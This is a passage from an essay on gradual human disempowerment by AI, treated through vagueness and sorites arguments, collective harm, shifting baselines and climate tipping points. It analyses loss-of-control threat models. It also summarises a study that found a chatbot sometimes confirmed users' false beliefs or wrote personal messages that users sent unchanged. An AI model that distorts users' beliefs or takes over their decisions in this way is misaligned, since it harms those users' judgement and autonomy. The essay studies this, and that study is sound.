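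The philosopher David Lewis, whom Gunnemyr quotes, said much the same about the Australian outback. People could draw its edge in many places, and Lewis thought nobody had been foolish enough to insist on one of them. A legislature that declares a catastrophe has to choose a line. If it chose the 600th transfer, it would be deciding how to use the word "catastrophe", so nobody could accuse it of getting the facts wrong.

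A third approach allows statements to be partly true. After n transfers, "People govern the agency" might be true to degree 1 − n/1,000, which is 0.7 after 300 transfers. On one common version, each step of the argument is then true to degree 0.999. This explains why every step is convincing even though the small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. An official could report the degree each year without saying yes or no, much as Sienicki and Sienicki represent influence by a number between 0 and 1.

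However, a duty to stop delegating is all or nothing, so somebody would still have to choose the degree of delegation at which it applies. The numbers used to measure that degree also need a justification, since handing over decisions about stationery should count for less than handing over the power to refuse benefits. Even with weights, people may be unable to say whether an agency that controls its budget but not its hiring is more or less governed than one that controls its hiring but not its budget.

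None of these theories removes the difficulty, because the edges of the doubtful range are vague too. There is no better reason to call the 400th transfer the first doubtful one than the 399th. More research might not help either. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an absolute borderline case, the question is incomplete, and no investigation can answer it. But under all three theories, an official can truthfully say that people no longer govern after 1,000 transfers. People can therefore know that a slow catastrophe has happened even though vagueness prevents them from finding its exact date.

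The philosopher Diana Raffman has suggested that when people judge a series step by step and then change their answer, they also revise their answers for the last few steps before the change. If so, an official who reviewed the agency every week might announce after 650 transfers that people had lost control some time ago, although she had reported otherwise at the time.

### The self-torturer

Even if everyone agreed on what "govern" meant, the agency might still make every transfer. In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out and compare the settings. He must then either stay where he is or move up by one in return for $10,000,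 and he can never move back down.

Each week, moving up one setting earns the self-torturer money and adds no pain he can notice, so he does it. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return all of it to go back to zero. He prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last, a pattern philosophers call intransitive preferences. Better information would not help him, since he can feel the highest settings every week. Quinn thought most people are like this man in some way, as Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) records. For example, thousands of extra bites of food or idle hours make a noticeable difference, even though no single one does.

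In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applies the puzzle to pollution. Andreou argues that a single person, or a group in perfect agreement, could do the same environmental damage that people often blame on conflicts of interest, as when each fisherman takes too much because the others will. If each bit of pollution brings a benefit that outweighs its negligible harm, an agent who follows their own informed preferences can still ruin the place where they live.

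This matters for AI because most accounts of gradual disempowerment rely on competition to explain it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" made under competitive pressure. An international agreement to end that competition would remove one reason to delegate decisions to AI, but if Andreou is right, it might not be enough. A world government with no rivals could still hand over one decision after another, because each transfer saved money and seemed harmless.

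### A thousand harmless contributions

Quinn's man harms only himself, but Derek Parfit imagined a two-part case, described in McMahan (2021), in which many people together harm others. In the first part, each of a thousand torturers gives a thousand tiny shocks to his own victim, which is obviously wrong. In the second, each torturer presses a button that gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much as before, but each of these "Harmless Torturers" can say that nobody would have felt any better if he had stayed at home.

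AI suppliers could be in a similar position. If one company took over all 1,000 decisions at an agency, people would know whom to hold responsible. If 1,000 companies each took over one decision at each of 1,000 agencies, every agency would still lose all its decisions, but each company could say that it had left 99.9% of each agency's decisions alone.

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that some contributions in such cases must make a difference. In what he calls a triggering case, most acts have no effect, but a few have a large one. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A customer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm from buying one is the suffering of one chicken. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes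 gradual loss of control in much this way, with "a critical event" as the trigger.

The torturers are a harder case, because no single press seems to trigger anything. Kagan replies that some press must make a difference. The victim says he is not in pain with no current and says he is with the full current, so his answer must change somewhere in between, and at that point the extra shock changes how he feels. He may not notice a difference between settings 66 and 67 when he compares them directly, but 67 might feel different to him from no current at all, even though 66 does not.

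Julia Nefsky objects that Kagan treats a sorites argument as proof of a sharp boundary. A victim who must answer yes or no has to switch at some point, even if his pain rises too smoothly for any one setting of the current to feel different from the last. Gunnemyr largely agrees with her. The main theories of vagueness imply that there is a boundary in the use of the word "pain", but not that the victim could feel it. Comparing each setting with no current doesn't settle the matter either, since it may be unclear whether setting 67 feels any different from zero.

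*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) offers what seems a better answer for delegation, which is that the harm comes in degrees and only the labels are vague. There may be no particular fish whose capture makes a population unhealthy, but each one caught can leave the population slightly less able to recover. Similarly, let V(n) be the value of the influence that people have after n transfers. The losses from the individual steps must add up to the whole loss:

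[V(0) − V(1)] + [V(1) − V(2)] + … + [V(999) − V(1,000)] = V(0) − V(1,000)

If the whole loss is 10,000 units, the average transfer costs 10 units, whether or not anybody notices. The transfers can't all be harmless.

Nefsky could reply that this assumes influence has a precise value at every step, which may be false. But delegation avoids the main difficulty with the torturers, which is that a pain nobody feels is hard to make sense of. People can lose influence without feeling anything. For example, an agency that can no longer reverse a decision has lost influence even when nobody wants to reverse it.

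Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that makes no difference should belong to the set. If the harm is graded, each supplier belongs to the set because it takes away a little influence, and it should count that loss against the benefits of its contract.

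### Judging the whole plan

The agency could avoid the self-torturer's mistake by choosing how many transfers to make in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each transfer saves 4 units, and that n transfers cost n²/100 units in lost influence. The cost rises faster than the number of transfers because each departure also removes somebody who could have covered for the others. The net benefit is

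4n − n²/100

| Transfers | Savings | Lost influence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 200 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 210 | 840 | 441 | 399 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | −6,000 |

The agency does best if it stops after 200 transfers, and after 400 it is no better off than when it started. Even the last of the 1,000 transfers does just under 20 units of harm. A ministry that treated any harm smaller than 20 units as negligible would approve them all and end up 6,000 units worse off.

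Knowing the best total doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop there. The 201st transfer would leave the agency worse off by only 0.01 units, which no audit would detect. The self-torturer is in a worse position, because at every setting he would prefer to take one more step. Quinn advised choosing an acceptable stopping point in advance and sticking to it. Critics ask how it can be rational for the self-torturer to keep to his plan when he would rather have the next $10,000.

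*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) considers an approach that asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. A reasonable answer is that people should revise a plan if they learn something they didn't know when they made it. The self-torturer knew from the start that the next step would look attractive, so its attractiveness gives him no new reason to continue. Likewise, the agency shouldn't make the 201st transfer just because it is cheap. It might have a reason to make the transfer if it learned that former staff could return to their old jobs within a week.

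Other philosophers try to explain why a step can be attractive and still be a mistake. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that moving up always satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he should always do it. Sergio Tenenbaum argued in a talk covered by The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) that a good solution would tell the man to take any step offered on its own, but allow or require him to stop somewhere in a series. An official reviewing an AI contract should therefore ask whether the agency would also sign the next hundred contracts like it. If it would, she should judge them all together.

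### Lines that everyone can see

The agency's transfers take 19 years, long enough for several changes of government. A published rule to stop at 200 can bind a minister's successors, whereas her private resolution won't. Laws often replace a vague standard with a number for similar reasons. People don't suddenly mature on the day they turn 18, and driving at 31 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 30. But if the law said only "drive safely", each driver would have to judge her own speed, and she could nearly always persuade herself that going slightly faster was safe. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) points out that the reasons for choosing a number are usually too vague to rule out one slightly higher or lower.

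The number of transfers at which an agency must stop doesn't have to be the number at which a word like "govern" no longer applies. In the example, the agency should stop after 200 transfers, while people clearly still govern it. A law could set a second line at 600 for declaring that people no longer govern it. Speed limits are likewise set well below the speed at which a crash becomes likely.

Some lines are also less arbitrary than a count of transfers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. An agency might let AI process every application while people still write the rules and decide which work to take back. A ban on transferring those higher powers would draw the line at a difference in kind. Some cases would still be doubtful, such as a minister who signs every rule that an AI recommends, but probably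 fewer than along a scale of 1,000 similar steps.

### How this differs from a slippery slope

A slippery-slope argument rests on a prediction that a first step will lead to others. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, predicts that competition will push companies and armies into one handover to AI after another, until a person's role may be little more than clicking to approve what AI proposes.

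Evidence that most agencies stopped after 50 transfers and stayed there would count against such a prediction. The chance of making every transfer also depends heavily on how likely each one is. If each transfer has a 99% chance of following the one before, the agency has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making all 1,000. If each has a 99.9% chance, the agency's chance of making them all rises to about 37%.

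The sorites argument involves no prediction. Its fault is in the reasoning from one step to the next, so it is equally faulty whether the agency makes all 1,000 transfers or none. Slippery slope and sorites arguments also tend to support different policies. A slippery slope is usually a reason to refuse the first step, whereas the agency in the example should make the first 200 transfers and then stop.

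The prediction still affects how useful a line is. If each transfer has a 99% chance of following the last, the agency has only a 13% chance of reaching 200, so a line would rarely have any effect. A line is much more useful if competition pushes that 99% closer to 100%.

### Why an arbitrary line can have authority

The company that wants the 201st contract might object that the limit could just as easily have been 210, and it would be right. In the example, compared with stopping at 200, stopping at 210 leaves the agency 1 unit worse off, while making all 1,000 transfers leaves it 6,400 units worse off. Everyone who cares about the outcome therefore has a strong reason to want a line somewhere near 200, but very little reason to argue about its exact position.

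A line like this has authority because some line is needed and because a legislature, or another legitimate body, has the right to choose it. A country can drive on the left or the right, but a driver who takes that as a reason to pick her own side will cause an accident. Some lines would still be indefensible. A limit of 990 transfers, for example, would take effect only after the agency had lost nearly everything the rule was meant to protect.

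The need to settle on some line is also a weaker defence of a particular line when the reasonable options are far apart and the choice between them has large effects, as with the fraction α in Greaves's test for existential catastrophe. People who favoured a different line can then fairly ask for better reasons and for a say in the decision.

Once a line exists, people will push to move it. A new minister may propose raising the limit to 201, arguing that one more transfer can't matter, which is the second premise of the sorites argument. Anyone who accepts that reason will then have to accept 202 as well. A good reason for moving the line would usually justify moving it a long way. For example, if the agency found that losing influence did only half as much harm as it had estimated, the best place to stop would be 400.

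## Shifting baselines and adaptive preferences

The agency's limit of 200 transfers will last only as long as people think it protects something. By year 40 in the imaginary country A, many don't. A 25-year-old voter assumes that parliaments have always ratified whatever the software recommends, so she sees no loss. Her grandfather remembers elections that changed the pension rules, but he says politics was exhausting and he is glad to be rid of it.

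A person whose baseline has shifted takes recent conditions as normal, so old parliamentary records might change her mind. A person with an adaptive preference remembers the earlier conditions but no longer wants what they offered, because his wants have shrunk to fit the options he has left. The records probably wouldn't change his mind, since he already knows what was lost.

### Forgetting how things were

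The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baselines in 1995. Each generation in his field took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured later declines from there. Pauly later wrote in The Solutions Journal that every generation judges "the world and society around it" in the same way. Pauly (2016) illustrated this in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* with photographs of anglers in Key West, Florida, posing with their trophies in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish get much smaller, but the anglers look just as proud.

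*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* defines two kinds of forgetting that researchers distinguish. In generational amnesia, younger and older people have different pictures of the change. In personal amnesia, someone's sense of the change doesn't match what happened during their own life. The young voter has generational amnesia. Her grandfather would have personal amnesia if he insisted that complaints to the benefits agency had always taken six weeks, though they took one week in year 0.

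Most of the evidence compares generations. In Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who haul nets from the beach recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 such studies from 30 countries, containing 77 measures of how people perceived their environment. Older people had higher baselines in 55 (86%) of the 64 measures with a clear direction, including 22 of the 23 that covered the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish.

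This pattern is consistent but less conclusive than it looks. Many of the studies asked people how much change they had noticed, and a man of 70 has had more time to notice change than a man of 25. The younger man is mistaken only if he treats the change he has seen as all the change there has been, as the beginners in Arraial do Cabo apparently did. Each study collected data at one point in time, so none followed a population's baseline as it fell. Soga and Gaston add that older people may misremember the past, and that journals may not have published studies that found no effect. Soga and Gaston also counted results without weighing their size, and about four-fifths of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others in similar work. None of this research is about political influence.

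### Getting used to it in five years

Baselines can also shift well within a lifetime. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990.

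People tweeted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual, but the effect faded if recent years had been unusual in the same way. After about five years of abnormal cold, further cold drew no extra tweets. The effect seemed to fade even sooner for unusually hot, humid weather, although that estimate is less precise. People were in effect comparing the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

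Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting on the weather because it no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. It was still worse in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of them, so the weather continued to make people unhappy after they had stopped commenting on it.

Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and Kasirzadeh uses the same image for accumulating AI risks. The story behind the image is wrong, because a healthy frog in slowly heated water normally tries to get out when it becomes uncomfortable. When the physiologist Friedrich Goltz tested this in 1869, the frog that stayed in the water was one whose brain he had removed. The Twitter users also differed from the frog in the story because they still felt the heat.

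People can stop commenting on extreme temperatures without forgetting them, and their politics may not change. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the research doesn't show whether people's views on climate change shifted as they stopped commenting. Those views also depend on ideology and on what people think scientists believe.

If people judged their political influence as they judge the weather, the speed of a decline would matter more than its size. Someone in country A who compared each year with five years earlier would never see a drop of more than 0.075, but would surely notice if influence fell by 0.5 in the first five years. The comparison is speculative because people write their political rights into laws and teach them in schools, which they don't do with past weather.

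### Ceasing to want what is gone

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster takes the idea of adaptive preferences from Aesop's fox, which can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster emphasizes that people adapt this way without noticing, unlike a monk who chooses his new preferences by training himself to want less.

The economist Amartya Sen used the idea of adaptive preferences to argue against measuring welfare by how satisfied people say they are. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows were in a very bad position. Sen argued that people with little hope of anything better learn not to complain. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had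 no clean water and showed no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that their conditions were bad.

Nussbaum's case suggests that shifting baselines and adaptive preferences often work together, since the women had nothing to compare their lives with and did not demand anything better. It is also a reason for caution about surveys in country A, where most people say life is fine. But these examples involve hunger and illness, which outsiders can recognise as harms whatever the victims say. It is much harder to show that a well-fed citizen who doesn't miss politics has been harmed.

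### What chatbot conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on whether people hand their judgement to AI. Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, one of them also at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, over a week in December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs were false, or that their value judgements or actions didn't fit their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals somebody's real values, they mostly measured the potential for three kinds of harm:

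- Reality distortion, for example when the chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is stalking him.
- Value judgement distortion, in which the user lets the chatbot decide what is right, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, in which the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

Neither deferring to the chatbot nor losing a skill was enough to count. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may still see the world accurately and live by their own values.

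Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no confirmed cases of distorted values, but this offers little reassurance because people who don't notice their values shifting have no reason to mention it.

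The researchers looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who give ratings may have changed. For instance, as the chatbot improved, fewer users may have reported simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

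Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values, often because they had realised this and regretted it. Approval therefore seems to depend on whether people notice the harm. Timing might explain part of the difference, since thumbs-up rates for all conversations rose from about 76% to 84% over the same period. The researchers also say that people may simply have a lasting desire to defer.

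This evidence shows that some individuals hand over personal judgements and like the result. It doesn't show that their preferences shrink, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time. It is even weaker evidence about society, since the researchers say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of harm they measured.

### Whose judgement counts

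Suppose 85% of country A's citizens say in year 40 that they prefer their lives to life in year 0. Anyone who calls their situation a catastrophe has to overrule their judgment.

Even if the citizens of year 0 would have been horrified by the change, that can't settle whether it was a catastrophe. Many Europeans in 1700 would have been horrified by a society in which women vote and hardly anyone goes to church. If we judged each generation by the standards of the one before, a lot of moral progress would count as disaster.

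Telling contented people that they have merely adapted is also insulting, and it can be said of almost anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has made this point about disabled people, who often say their lives are good and find that others don't believe them. A government that took this attitude could dismiss any vote it disliked, and so take away the influence people have while trying to protect it.

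Some philosophers try to avoid this by examining where a preference came from instead of whether it is correct. Elster suggests checking whether people are free both to do something and not to do it. If they are, a lack of options can't explain why they want to do it. In year 5, a citizen who could see a human caseworker but prefers the agent passes this test. In year 40 there are no caseworkers, so nobody can pass it. Her contentment is then only weak evidence, though it may still be real, since she may have preferred the agent all along.

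The check misses preferences that somebody manufactured while every option was still open, as country A's media companies did with their irresistible entertainment. An alternative test could be whether a citizen would keep her preference after learning how she came to have it. But everyone's tastes are shaped by things they didn't choose, and a woman who grew up with the agents might learn how hers were formed and not mind.

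Serene Khader, who writes about women in poverty, objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they couldn't think for themselves, since many of them are choosing sensibly among bad options. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and thought it over. She wants outsiders who suspect a preference is of this kind to discuss it with the people concerned rather than overrule them.

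The first condition is difficult to apply to country A because people disagree about whether a flourishing life requires a say in government. The last condition is easier because the country could test it by giving randomly chosen districts real control over their benefits offices for five years, then letting them decide whether to keep it. If nearly all of them kept it, their earlier contentment probably reflected a lack of options. It would be hard to keep calling their situation a catastrophe if nearly all of them handed control back. A narrow majority for keeping control would be weak evidence, since people tend to prefer whatever they already have.

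Country A can run this experiment only before year 18, while it still has officials who know how to run a benefits office. After that, neither the citizens nor their critics can find out what people would choose. It therefore seems better to ask whether people can still go back than whether they approve of where they are. Nobody needs to overrule people who have a workable way back and don't take it, but approval from people who have no such option can't show that the loss was harmless. Someone who cares only about how happy people are may reasonably object that the citizens of year 40 are happy.

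### Whether people would push back

Jedlička would doubt that country A gets this far unopposed. He objects that gradual scenarios leave out meaningful opposition, drawing partly on reactance theory in psychology, which predicts that people who see a threat to a freedom they value will try to restore that freedom. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are now often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

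Reactance, however, requires people to notice the threat and to value the freedom. Shifting baselines make the threat harder to notice, and people whose preferences have adapted may not value the freedom. The machine-breakers were defending their livelihoods, and lost wages are hard to miss. A backlash over jobs therefore seems much more likely than one over who can amend the rules of a benefits agency. Some people will also defend the new arrangements. Jedlička expects workers whose incomes depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists".

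The Twitter evidence partly supports Jedlička, because it shows that people stayed unhappy after they stopped complaining. He concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts, seemingly without warning, and an unhappy but silent population could behave this way. But unrest in year 30 would come twelve years after the last capable officials had retired. Jedlička also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

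His point about differences between countries may be a stronger objection to the gradual scenarios, because shifting baselines are most dangerous if every country changes together. He expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If a neighbouring country kept its human officials, country A's young voter wouldn't need to remember the past, because she could see an alternative across the border.

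### Records and promises

Country A could also record its starting point, including which decisions officials could reverse, how long it took them, and how often an election changed a policy. A recent starting date can hide earlier losses. In 2012, a British conservation agency set restoration goals for Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using only the previous ten years of data. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* notes that this ignored two centuries of losses. Someone independent should keep the record, since memories are unreliable. A researcher quoted in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) says that "nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring".

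A record helps only if people care about what is in it. Soga and Gaston warn that information about the past often has a small and short-lived effect. They would rather restore some natural places so that people can experience what they have been missing. The political equivalent would be to leave some real decisions to ordinary citizens, even where an AI system could make them more cheaply.

People can also judge in advance. Before the first transfer, a citizens' assembly in country A could state which losses its successors should treat as an emergency, and why. The assembly should also say what would change its mind, such as twenty years of reliable service from the agents. Later generations shouldn't have to obey it, for the same reason that nobody today has to obey the churchgoers of 1700. But the assembly could require them to repeat the district experiment every ten years before they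 discard its advice, and to keep enough trained officials to do so. The grandfather might still vote to give his district's office back to the agents, but there would be much better reason to believe he meant it if he had just spent five years helping to run it.

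## Danger limits and tipping points in climate policy

A citizens' assembly that wanted to define an emergency in advance would have one large precedent in climate policy. Global warming is also a slow-onset risk, and nearly every government has agreed on a limit to it. Governments took 23 years to move from the word "dangerous" to the present numerical limits, and scientists still argue about what those limits mean.

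### From "dangerous" to two degrees

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments aimed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They did not state what concentration of greenhouse gases would be dangerous, or how anyone should decide. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) traces the figure of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures to the early 1990s. Governments formally adopted it in 2012, three years after a summit in Copenhagen. By 2015 more than a hundred countries wanted 1.5 °C instead. In the Paris Agreement that December, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C.

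Scientists could describe the effects of each level of warming. Very hot days, for example, become about six times as common at 1 °C of warming and more than twenty times as common at 2 °C. National Geographic reports that the scientific panels that suggested 2 °C in the early 1990s wanted to keep the fairly stable climate of the previous 12,000 years. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that 1.9 °C is safe or that 2.1 °C is a disaster. Knutti and colleagues write that "no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target". This seems to conflict slightly with the early panels' suggestion, unless "assessment" means a full review of the evidence like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose mandate forbids it to recommend policy.

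Choosing a number also required judging which risks are acceptable, and to whom. A global average can look tolerable even when people in the worst-affected places are in danger. If governments had set a limit that avoided every risk, the world would probably have passed it already. They settled the number partly by bargaining. Knutti and colleagues call 2 °C a political consensus about what policymakers thought both achievable and tolerable, and compare it to agreeing on a single speed limit for all roads.

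Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) take a more favourable view in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, arguing that the Paris limits properly reflect what scientists know about the risks. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the evidence can justify serious worry about the range from 1.5 °C to 2 °C without singling out a point within it. Schellnhuber's institute, PIK, also argues in *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development* that temperature is a practical choice because every national delegation could take a position on a temperature limit, which is hard to imagine with a limit on ocean heat content.

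### Deciding when the world has passed 1.5 °C

The Paris Agreement does not define what counts as reaching a given level of warming. The IPCC uses a twenty-year average because single years vary too much. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), which notes the missing definition, estimates that 2024 was 1.51 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average and 2025 was 1.39 °C warmer. If one year were enough, the world would have broken the 1.5 °C limit in 2024 and returned below it in 2025, although emissions had not fallen.

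The choice of measure matters a great deal at the end of 2026 because a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, has added to long-term warming. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, reports that November was the first month on record to reach 2 °C, though other datasets can differ by 0.1 °C and may put it slightly lower. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) gives the European Union's forecast for the four-year average. The table combines their figures with those of Forster and colleagues.

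| Measure | Warming since 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | 2.05 °C |
| 2026 so far | About 1.6 °C |
| Average of 2023–2026, projected | Above 1.5 °C |
| Twenty-year average centred on the present, partly projected | About 1.4–1.5 °C |
| Human-caused warming in 2025 | 1.37 °C |
| Average of 2016–2025 | 1.26 °C |

People can cite the first three rows as evidence that the world has passed 1.5 °C, or the last three as evidence that it hasn't. Only the twenty-year average matches the IPCC's method, so most climate scientists would say that the world hasn't passed the limit yet.

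Using a twenty-year average delays confirmation that warming has crossed the 1.5 °C limit by about a decade. Hausfather assigns the average for 2001–2020 to the year 2011, so confirming a crossing in 2030 would take measurements up to the end of 2039. At the current rate of human-caused warming, about 0.27 °C per decade, warming would by then be around 1.75 °C. Scientists avoid the wait by extending the trend or by estimating the human-caused part of the warming separately. Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030, while Hausfather expects the twenty-year average to get there between 2026 and 2029. Any timely declaration will therefore depend partly on a forecast.

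### A jump that is hard to undo

A negotiated limit doesn't require anything special to happen at that temperature. Parts of the climate may nevertheless have tipping points, past which a change continues by itself. A standard model shows how:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system and h is an outside push. For an ice sheet, x = −1 could stand for a large sheet and x = 1 for one that has mostly gone, while h stands for warming. When h is 0, the system can rest in either state. If something nudges x from −1 to −0.9, dx/dt is −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, so x moves back towards −1. The dividing point between the two states is x = 0, and a system pushed past it moves to the other resting state.

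Suppose h now rises slowly from 0, with x starting at −1. The resting state moves only to −0.88 when h is 0.2, and to −0.63 when h is 0.38. As h rises, the resting state and the pivot move towards each other, and they meet and disappear when h reaches about 0.385. The state then moves to about 1.15. Raising h from 0 to 0.38 moves x by 0.37, and raising it by another 0.01 moves x by almost 1.8.

Reducing h to 0.38 again doesn't restore the old state. Even at h = 0 the system stays on the new side, at x = 1, and it returns only when h falls below about −0.385. This is called hysteresis, which means that undoing a change requires going back well past the point where it happened.

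A short overshoot may be harmless because the jump starts slowly. If h rises from 0.38 to 0.395 for 5 units of time and then drops to 0.3, x returns to its old side. If h stays at 0.395 for 20 units before dropping, x has already passed the pivot and continues to the new state. Many systems have no such jump. In the simpler model dx/dt = −x + h, x follows h up and down, and people can undo a change by reversing its cause.

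### Warning signs and their errors

In the first model, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears its tipping point. The rate at which x returns to its resting state is 3x² − 1, which falls to zero at the tipping point.

| Push, h | Resting state | Rate of return | Time for half of a small disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
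| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 3.6 |

Recovery takes about ten times as long at h = 0.38 as at h = 0, although the resting state has moved only part of the way to the pivot. Researchers can't disturb an ocean current to see how fast it recovers, so they look for signs of slow recovery in its natural fluctuations. As recovery slows, each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely, and the fluctuations should get larger.

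This method can miss a jump. When h is 0.3, the pivot is at about −0.34, so a single shock that raises x by 0.5 tips the system even though it was still recovering quickly from small disturbances. If h rises fast, there may also be too few measurements to show recovery slowing before the jump.

False alarms also occur, because fluctuations can grow when the weather becomes more variable or the instruments change, and some systems slow down without having a tipping point. If real tipping points are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 out of 100 systems are approaching a tipping point, and that a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the others. The test would produce 26 alarms, 18 of them false.

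Real records are often short as well. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay (2022) mentions possible warning signals in the Amazon, parts of the Greenland ice sheet and perhaps the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm water north. The AMOC has weakened by about 15% in fifty years, but scientists can't yet clearly distinguish this from natural variation.

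### Where the climate's tipping points might be

Armstrong McKay and nine colleagues reviewed more than 220 papers and identified 16 parts of the climate system that probably have tipping points. They call tipping "possible" once warming passes their lowest estimate of the threshold, and "likely" once it passes their central estimate. These are six of the 16:

| Change | Central estimate | Range |
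|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.0 °C |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C |
| Die-off of warm-water corals | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.0 °C |
| Collapse of deep mixing in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8 °C | 1.1–3.8 °C |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest, from warming alone | 3.5 °C | 2.0–6.0 °C |
| Collapse of the AMOC | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C |

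In 2022, when warming was 1.1–1.2 °C, five of the 16 changes were already possible. Four of those five become likely at 1.5 °C.

Armstrong McKay and his colleagues count a change as a tipping point if it sustains itself past a threshold and has large effects, even if it is neither abrupt nor irreversible. Coral die-off might take a decade. The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would take hundreds to thousands of years to raise the sea level by more than ten metres, and warming would have to stay above the threshold for a few decades to start that process. Armstrong McKay also denies that crossing these thresholds would mean "game over", because most of the changes likely near 1.5 °C would add little to global warming in the short term.

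### Have the corals tipped?

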